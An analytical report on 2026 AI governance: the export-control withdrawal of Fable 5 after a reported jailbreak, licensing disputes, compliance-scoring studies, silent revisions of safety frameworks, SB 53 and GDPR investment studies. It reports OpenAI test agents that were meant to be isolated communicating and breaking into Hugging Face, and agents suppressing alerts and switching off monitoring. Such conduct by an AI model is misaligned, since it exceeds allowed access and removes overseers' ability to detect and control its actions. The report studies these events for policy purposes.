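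On the night of 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon called administration officials to report that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. The warning carried some weight because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and would not lightly damage its own investment. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or remove the models.

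The two sides disagree about what happened next. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted by the IAPP, a privacy association. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic's first position was that the problem was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Fortune (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had no earlier sign that the government saw Fable as a threat. All these sources are anonymous and have a side to defend, but even the official's account describes only hours of negotiation.

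The directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. It barred access by all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

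#### The legal authority

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for the letter. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation lets it require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

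The legal dispute is mainly about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Users of Fable 5 receive its answers but never its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department has usually treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a "release" of it. The government could reply that a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them. But export rules on software similarly don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export of its source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the code from the program.

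The legal objection seems strong, but it had little time to have an effect, because an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June and the department lifted the controls a week later.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), sent on 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick 12 questions about the department's power and procedure. They asked, for example, whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had followed the interagency process that the 2018 law requires for identifying emerging technologies. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the department's letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

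#### The evidence of danger

Kessler also denied that the decision rested on a phone call. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office that does such work. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and later safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic may have chosen the most favourable part of CAISI's opinion, and Kessler may have been referring to classified assessments. CAISI has not published the evaluation that would settle the matter.

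Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These results are good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report posed no new danger, but weaker evidence about what else a determined attacker could have done with the same technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

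The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a single anonymous source who said that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. If so, tests of the jailbreak would address only part of the government's case.

#### What the controls changed

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

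Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would stay limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to major new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

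This is one of the clearest cases of officials changing how a company deployed a model. The directive caused the withdrawal, and the new classifier targeted the exact technique that had prompted the directive. The safety benefit is much less certain, because weaker models on the market could already do what the classifier now blocked.

Officials may have wanted time to strengthen the government's defences more than they wanted a better classifier. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's comment that the model should stay locked down until that work was done, perhaps within a few weeks. The June order had set a deadline of 2 July for the first part of the work, and Lutnick lifted the controls two days before that deadline. The dates fit this explanation, but they fit the official explanation, that Anthropic cooperated, equally well.

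### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

On the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. The administration had approved a wide release by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, collects these statements and concludes that the scheme is voluntary in name only.

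The think tank infers that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The timing alone does not prove this, since OpenAI already had a testing agreement with CAISI and said it wanted to help design a repeatable process. Testimony from Kessler, the head of export controls, is better evidence. When a congressman asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's pathway. His answer gives developers good reason to treat a request as an instruction.

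Critics on both the left and the right call the result licensing, and most of them object more to its arbitrariness than to its strictness. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress worries that a president could give political allies early access to a powerful model and deny it to opponents, though it does not allege that this has happened. Transformer calls the June action the worst version of a licensing regime because officials applied it after release and without agreed thresholds, but it accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight.

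Another objection is that the restrictions help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that they could slow American innovation and give Chinese companies an advantage in selling competing models. Trump gave the same reason for postponing the May order. A delay of 12 or even 19 days seems too short to affect competition with China much, but a company facing the sudden withdrawal of its model may lose customers for longer than the withdrawal lasts.

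*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, defends the order as a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order, because the new order creates a government benchmark that could measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Biden's order required reporting based on the computing power used in training, which is a much weaker indicator of what a model can do. The new order's advantage depends on the quality of the benchmark, which outsiders cannot check while the government keeps it classified.

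Even Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Sacks had helped to stop a voluntary review in May because it might become licensing, yet according to IAPP he supported the export controls in June. By then the practical disagreement was mostly about who should decide and by what rules.

### The unpublished framework

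On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the AI framework was final and that industry representatives would meet the next day to discuss it (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official gave no details of the framework's contents. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the White House still had not published the framework by 13 October. At that point it was still unclear which models the framework covers or whether developers may share those models with allied governments.

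*Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) summarises a leak to Axios that partly describes the framework. The government would review closed models in secure environments, and the developer's own employees would face limits on using a new model during the 30 days. Open models would be exempt, so if the leak is accurate, the framework would not cover the releases that nobody can reverse. One practical reason for the exemption is that several of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese and unlikely to volunteer their models to the NSA. But the exemption would also apply if an American company released an open model with dangerous abilities.

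De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical details must stay secret but argues that the basic rules need not. For decades, export controls on encryption have used published thresholds, such as key length, while the government has kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy proposes a similar public threshold for AI, along with a time limit on each review and release by default when that limit is reached. The government would also have to explain how it chooses the organisations that get early access, which numbered about 100 by August.

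A default release date would have mattered for GPT-5.6, because OpenAI's customers did not know how long the limited preview would last. The threshold is harder to write, because a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks depends on the tools around it and on how well the testers use it, whereas anyone can measure the length of an encryption key. Still, officials could publish the categories of ability that concern them without revealing the tests.

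The secrecy soon led to litigation. In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies in early September and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

### The July break-in and the responses to it

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Yeshiva World's *AI OVERSIGHT* reports that OpenAI described the evaluation as a controlled test separate from normal customer use. However, an independent investigation by METR found in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

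Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the White House completed its framework only weeks after agents had breached companies. The June order had already set the deadline, so the breaches did not prompt the framework, though they may have influenced its contents. The framework may also be poorly suited to this kind of incident, because it provides for access to a model shortly before release, and the break-in happened during a company's own testing, when a release may not have been near.

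The voluntary guidance on agent incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA fits better because it also covers training and evaluation. It appeared about three months after the break-in. At an event on recent failures to contain AI agents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that voluntary reports from companies had not been enough. Arnold called for mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and for the government to build its capacity to respond before the next major incident.

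California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had called the break-in a "warning shot". The lawsuit came about four months after the incident and does not depend on an existing rule for AI agents. It is close to the approach favoured in Gans's second model, in which developers take more care if they expect to pay for harm. A single lawsuit is unlikely to have that effect until other developers can see how much losing one costs.

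### Reacting fast and being prepared

The federal government acted much faster than the legislation in the earlier timelines. The framework was final 118 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, or about 1.3 capability doublings at METR's fastest rate, compared with about eight and a half for the EU's duties on model developers. This comparison is too favourable to the United States, because the framework is voluntary and would fail Liu's test of a substantive response. The export-control letter, which came 66 days after the announcement, would pass.

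A prepared government has decided before an emergency how serious a flaw must be to justify withdrawing a model, who will check the evidence, which law applies and what the developer must do to have the model reinstated. On 12 June the government had a testing office with access to Anthropic's models, but it had published no answer to any of these questions. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration quoted by PYMNTS, blamed the lack of "preparatory work" and expert hiring on officials' dismissive attitude to the risks. Khan may be partisan, since he worked for the other party, but IFP's estimate of CAISI's needs is consistent with his criticism.

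Developers were not fully prepared either. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown. The industry also had no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic's own tests suggest that Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion. With such a scale, the two sides could at least have argued on 12 June about the score rather than about whether the problem was real.

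Still, there was a case for acting quickly. Officials had a report of a possible national security threat, no time to test it thoroughly and a model already in public use. Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled, so it could switch the model off and later back on. Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to undo would favour a short withdrawal over waiting, provided that the government investigates and reverses its decision. It did so in 18 days. The withdrawal still harmed customers, who lost a product without warning, and Anthropic, which had to negotiate without knowing what would satisfy the government.

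It is uncertain how far these lessons apply elsewhere. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in March, so nobody can cleanly separate concern about the model from hostility towards the company. The administration may have treated GPT-5.6 more gently because it had better relations with OpenAI, or just because OpenAI agreed to a limited release before launch. Few other governments could have done the same, because few have a frontier developer within their jurisdiction. It is also unclear whether the withdrawal prevented an attack, since no comparable model with the same jailbreak stayed on the market.

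The Atlantic Council proposes that in future emergencies the government should have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before suspending a widely used model, and send the finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The time limit would not have shortened the Fable withdrawal, which ended well within 30 days. The written finding would probably have mattered more, because officials would have had to compare Fable 5 with the models already on sale before they acted. But requiring proof of ongoing harm may be too strict for the gravest risks, since the government could not act on strong evidence of a danger that nobody had yet exploited.

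## Studies that score whether companies keep their promises to governments

Scoring studies cover many companies at once, whereas case reports such as those on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 follow a single release closely, often in unusual circumstances. In a scoring study, a researcher turns a promise into a list of items that anyone could check, reads what each company has published, and awards points where there is evidence. The main weakness is that the companies usually write the evidence themselves.

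### The White House pledges of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed voluntary pledges to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The eight commitments cover testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated images and sound, publishing what models can and cannot do, researching social risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer detection. The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

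*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from their wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

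The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Some of the paper's group averages do not match the individual scores it lists, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on all three indicators, which covered cybersecurity for the weights, limits on which staff could access them, and a programme to detect insider threats. Only Anthropic had published evidence of an insider-threat programme.

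The 11 companies may have protected their weights without saying so publicly. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything, and a company has good reason to keep some security details secret. Some signatories also train few models of their own. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That seems right for basic facts, such as whether a company has an insider-threat programme, but less so for how the programme works.

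Some of the high scores are just as hard to interpret. The average score for marking AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but many companies earned those points only because they made no image or audio models. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to NIST's AI consortium, although it was unclear whether members used it to share information on risks. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse. The White House had not defined how much action was enough, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step.

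The 52% is therefore best read as the share of promised actions for which companies had published some evidence. It could be higher or lower than the share of promises they kept.

### What has changed since the end of 2024

The scores reflect what companies had done by the end of 2024. At that time, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with the office that became CAISI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so at least four of the 16 companies would probably earn that point today.

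Some of the pledges now have a legal counterpart. California's SB 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights. If someone repeated the study, this requirement alone would probably raise the lowest score, even if no company had changed its security.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that AI developers' transparency improved at first and then declined, as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The index scores developers on 100 indicators, covering the data and computing power used to build a model, the model itself and its use. It measures how much companies disclose, whether or not they had promised to.

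A point is also weak evidence of the quality of a practice, as later events showed. OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to earn the point for testing their models against every risk named in the pledges, which included the control of autonomous systems. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The score was correct, because OpenAI had published evidence of such tests in 2024. But the indicator could not show whether the tests were good enough, or whether OpenAI would contain much more capable agents 18 months later.

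### Companies that rewrite their promises

A company can also keep all its promises by weakening them. This is easy to do with safety frameworks, because each developer writes its own and can revise it. Twelve developers published one after the 2024 Seoul summit. Earlier studies scored these frameworks at a single point in time, so they could not show whether a company had previously promised more.

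Zhu collected the public versions of all 12 frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of the change.

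The result is the silent revision rate, which has two forms:

strict rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient rate = S ÷ M

The eight revisions for which a company had published an account contained 392 material changes (M). Companies left 118 of these out of their accounts entirely (S) and identified 134 only partly (P), for example by saying that requirements for safeguards had changed without saying how. The strict rate, which counts both groups, was therefore 252 ÷ 392, or 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only the changes left out entirely, was 118 ÷ 392, or 30%.

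| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

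xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu gives no rate for them. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the overall rates to about 71% and 43%.

The rates also depend on the unit counted. A changelog may describe a whole section in one line, so splitting that section into many commitments makes silence look more common. When Zhu counted sections instead, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

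Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to about 48% if the total also includes the 173 new commitments. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because nobody weighted the commitments by importance. By the strict measure, companies made 70% of the weakenings silently, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

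In an early version of its framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the change in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. It later replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions.

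A weaker text does not prove that a company behaves worse, since the company may have dropped a test that turned out to be useless or may continue a practice it no longer promises. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything.

The coding is the study's weakest part. One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the data first, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually. After more Claude runs gave some different results, Zhu re-examined those rows and recoded many changes from silent to partly announced, which lowered the lenient rate but not the strict one. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a company had announced a change was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, mostly because they distinguished full from partial announcements differently. Their strict rates on that sample were 52% and 55%,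 compared with Zhu's 58%.

Zhu was the only person who coded anything, and the models used as coders all came from one of the developers under study. The broad finding that companies leave many changes out of their own accounts looks fairly secure, but the exact percentages are less certain.

A redline, a copy of the new text with every edit marked, would solve most of this. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for its largest. Zhu traced one redlined revision in full and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the shorter summaries published with it left out two.

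### Signatories of the EU Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. If signing changed what companies disclose, signatories should document their models better than other developers. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) made roughly this comparison in *MÖVE*, a benchmark to help German public offices choose a language model.

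Their transparency test has 21 questions, 20 of them taken from the Code's requirements. Each question is worth up to two points, so the maximum is 42. The researchers answered the questions for 39 models, using developers' websites, model cards and technical papers. The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the 21 others averaged 26.3.

The remaining question is whether the developer has signed the Code, and a yes earns two points. Without that question, the signatories' average falls to 25.6, slightly below that of non-signatories. The MÖVE comparison therefore offers no evidence that signatories disclose more about their models.

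It is also weak evidence that signing has no effect. The 18 models came from only four companies: Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other group included more open-weight models, whose developers reveal the architecture by releasing the model. Many of the models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the Code existed. The AI Act gives developers until August 2027 to make such models comply, so their documentation is a poor test of the Code.

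Apertus 70B scored highest, with 38 points. Its developer, Swiss AI, had not signed the Code but had designed the model with the AI Act in mind. A law can evidently influence a developer that has not signed the accompanying pledge, so the comparison between signatories and others is even harder to interpret.

The gaps were similar in both groups. Of the 39 models, 85% came with no information on the energy used in training, and only seven had full documentation of how the developer selected and prepared the training data. Dalerci and colleagues conclude that signing did not make developers more open about data or computing power.

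### How SB 53 turns promises into duties

Unlike the White House pledges, SB 53 is binding, and it specifies what companies must disclose. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* and a summary by the law firm O’Melveny set out its main duties. A large frontier developer, meaning one with yearly revenue above $500 million, must:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days along with a justification;
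- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services regular assessments of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office.

The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

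*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they hold most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then verify what the companies say. This is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing information that lawmakers can use later, much as Casper and colleagues recommend.

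Companies still largely choose what their frameworks contain. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, so it can lower that risk by promising less. *Silent Revision* shows no sign of a rush to do so. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 72% in later ones. The strict silent revision rate rose from 60% to 67%. With three revisions before and five after, neither difference means much, but the figures don't support the idea that the duty to justify changes made revisions easier to follow.

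### The first year of SB 53

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach embarrassing because, he said, the law basically requires companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

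Such complaints are hard to resolve because, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a framework. Changes to frameworks raise the same problem. Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision but no explanation of the revision, although the duty to publish a justification was already in force. This may not be a breach, because SB 53 does not define a material modification and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments rather than to the whole framework. Still, it is an obvious case for a regulator to look into.

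The Hugging Face break-in was a harder test of the law's verification provisions. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general's office was also investigating and subpoenaed the company in October.

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These incidents, which the company reported itself, were not necessarily cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI still withheld the full list of incidents and answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’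 summer hacking spree* (2026).

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports on the incident (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and nuisance laws that long predate frontier AI. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI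 to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, and those demands probably matter more than the penalties. A breach of SB 53 could still matter in the case, because unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices generally.

The complaint also points to a limit of any duty to report incidents, because a company cannot promptly report an incident it has not noticed. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. In October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, so the problem is continuing.

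Verifying compliance also requires staff. In November 2025, less than two months before SB 53 took effect, Bonta was still planning to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

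The first year's evidence that companies produce documents is therefore stronger than its evidence that anyone has checked them. Comparing a public count of the incidents reported to the Office of Emergency Services with incidents that came to light in other ways would give some idea of how many go unreported.

### Disclosure, audits and conduct

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in laws that require developers to describe their training data. The required information may be insufficient for the law's purpose, officials may be unable to check it, and developers may publish it without changing what they do. SB 53 covers a different subject but could fail in the same ways. For example, a company's framework might satisfy the law without showing whether its safeguards work, or the company might publish an alarming assessment and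 release the model anyway.

Independent audits could help check whether companies keep their promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts see confidential records, interview staff and publish their conclusions without revealing confidential information. An auditor could confirm that a company protects its model weights, which Wang and colleagues could not do from public documents.

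Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for leading developers; it gives auditors more confidential information and relies less on the company's word. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, including the one at which an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain from such a system. But Brundage and colleagues openly acknowledge a major difficulty, that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems.

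### Whether the government caused the behaviour

Even a perfect score confirmed by an auditor would not show that the company acted because of its promise. Early signatories of the White House pledges scored higher than later ones, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already fitted the pledges better. The researchers' automated search for evidence also went back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. In April 2023, for instance, three months before it signed, OpenAI announced a programme that rewards people for reporting software flaws.

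Companies also have commercial reasons to do some of what they promised. All 16 published what their models can do, which any company would want customers to know. Other practices meet commitments to several governments at once. Anthropic keeps a public page that matches its actions to its commitments, and the same risk assessments count towards the White House pledges, the G7 code and the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that developers often respond to public assessments. If so, researchers who score companies would deserve some of the credit for later improvements.

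A better study would score the same companies before and after they signed, alongside similar companies that did not sign. The estimated effect of the promise is then

(signatories' later score − their earlier score) − (other companies' later score − their earlier score)

In an invented example, signatories' scores rise from 40% to 70% while other companies' scores rise from 35% to 55%. The signatories gained 30 points, but the other companies gained 20 without signing, so the estimated effect of the promise is 10 points. This estimate assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the promise. It would be too high if companies tend to sign when they are already planning to improve.

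Researchers could use existing differences between companies as small tests. Apple signed the White House pledges a year after the first group, so researchers could compare its published practices in early 2024 with those a year later. xAI signed only the EU Code's chapter on safety and security. If the Code has an effect, xAI's published security practices should improve more than its documentation of training data. But each test covers a single company, and there are so few frontier developers that even a well-designed study could give only a rough estimate.

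Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done on each commitment six months after signing, partly to clarify whether signing changed what they did. Such a report would be more useful with a record of what each company was already doing when it signed. Researchers may struggle to reconstruct that record later because companies often remove old documents from their websites.

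## Before-and-after studies of what rules do to development and deployment

Researchers can compare companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't, before and after the pledge, a design called difference-in-differences. Without an experiment, this is about as close as researchers can get to showing what a rule caused. They lack good examples for frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from the EU's data-protection law and a New York City law on hiring software.

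### How difference-in-differences works

Suppose a region adopts a rule on personal data, and the yearly number of investments in its start-ups then falls from 100 to 90. Over the same period, the number rises from 100 to 120 in a similar region with no such rule.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region with the rule | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Region without the rule | 100 | 120 | +20 |
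| Difference between the changes | | | −30 |

A simple before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 10 deals. But if the first region would otherwise have grown as fast as the second, it would have had 120 deals, so the estimated loss is 30. Anything that affects both regions equally, such as a change in interest rates, cancels out.

Researchers can check whether the two regions moved in parallel before the rule, but they cannot observe whether the regions would have continued to do so without it. The method also assumes that the rule does not affect the comparison region. Suppose both regions would have had 105 deals without the rule, but investors moved 15 from the first region to the second because of it. The first region would then have 90 deals and the second 120. The method would estimate a loss of 30 deals in the first region, twice the true loss of 15, because it counts each moved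 deal twice.

### Investment after the GDPR

The EU adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. Firms that handle the personal data of people in the EU must have a legal basis such as consent, protect the data, and let people see, correct and erase it. Firms that break the rules risk a fine of up to 4% of yearly revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The GDPR is a reasonable analogue for AI rules because both set broad principles and leave companies unsure at first what will count as compliance.

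Investors react quickly to uncertainty, so researchers looked early for GDPR's effects on venture capital. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) provided a first estimate within six months of enforcement. The final version, published in 2021, used deals from January 2014 to April 2019. Its main result, according to the publisher's summary, *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), was that EU ventures had 26.1% fewer monthly deals relative to American ones. The fall was about 31% for ventures that relied more on data and 34% for early-stage deals.

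The timing of the fall in deals also suggests that the GDPR caused it. Deals for consumer-facing firms, which tend to be more exposed to the law, fell significantly between its adoption and its enforcement, while deals for firms that sell to other businesses fell only once enforcement began in May 2018. Counting only from that date would miss part of the effect, because some investors reacted to the announcement.

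American investors who left Europe may have put the money into American start-ups, which would inflate the estimate as in the example above. This probably does not explain most of the fall, because the researchers found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world outside the United States. A more serious limitation is that their data end less than a year after enforcement began, and the effects were largest in the first six months.

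Some of the same researchers later studied which investors pulled back. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment*, used data up to the end of 2019 and found that deals led by American investors in the EU fell by about 21% relative to American ventures. The estimated fall for deals by EU investors was 13%, which was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that EU investors carried on as before, because a 13% fall would be large if real. Joint deals between EU and American investors became about 37% more likely, mostly with the Americans in a secondary role, which offset part of the decline. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year but reports that the pullback moderated over time.

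Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper using a stricter triple-difference design. They compare industries that depend heavily on data with industries that do not, in both Europe and the United States. This controls for any general weakening of European investment, which would affect both kinds of industry. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% relative to the other groups.

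The estimates of 26%, 21% and 19% measure different things, so their decline does not show that the effect shrinks as methods improve. The 19% estimate counts only how much further data-heavy industries fell than others, so it would miss any harm the GDPR did to all industries alike. Together, the estimates make it fairly likely that the law reduced American investment in European start-ups for a year or more. They are much weaker evidence about its total cost. Two of the researchers acknowledge funding from Data Catalyst.

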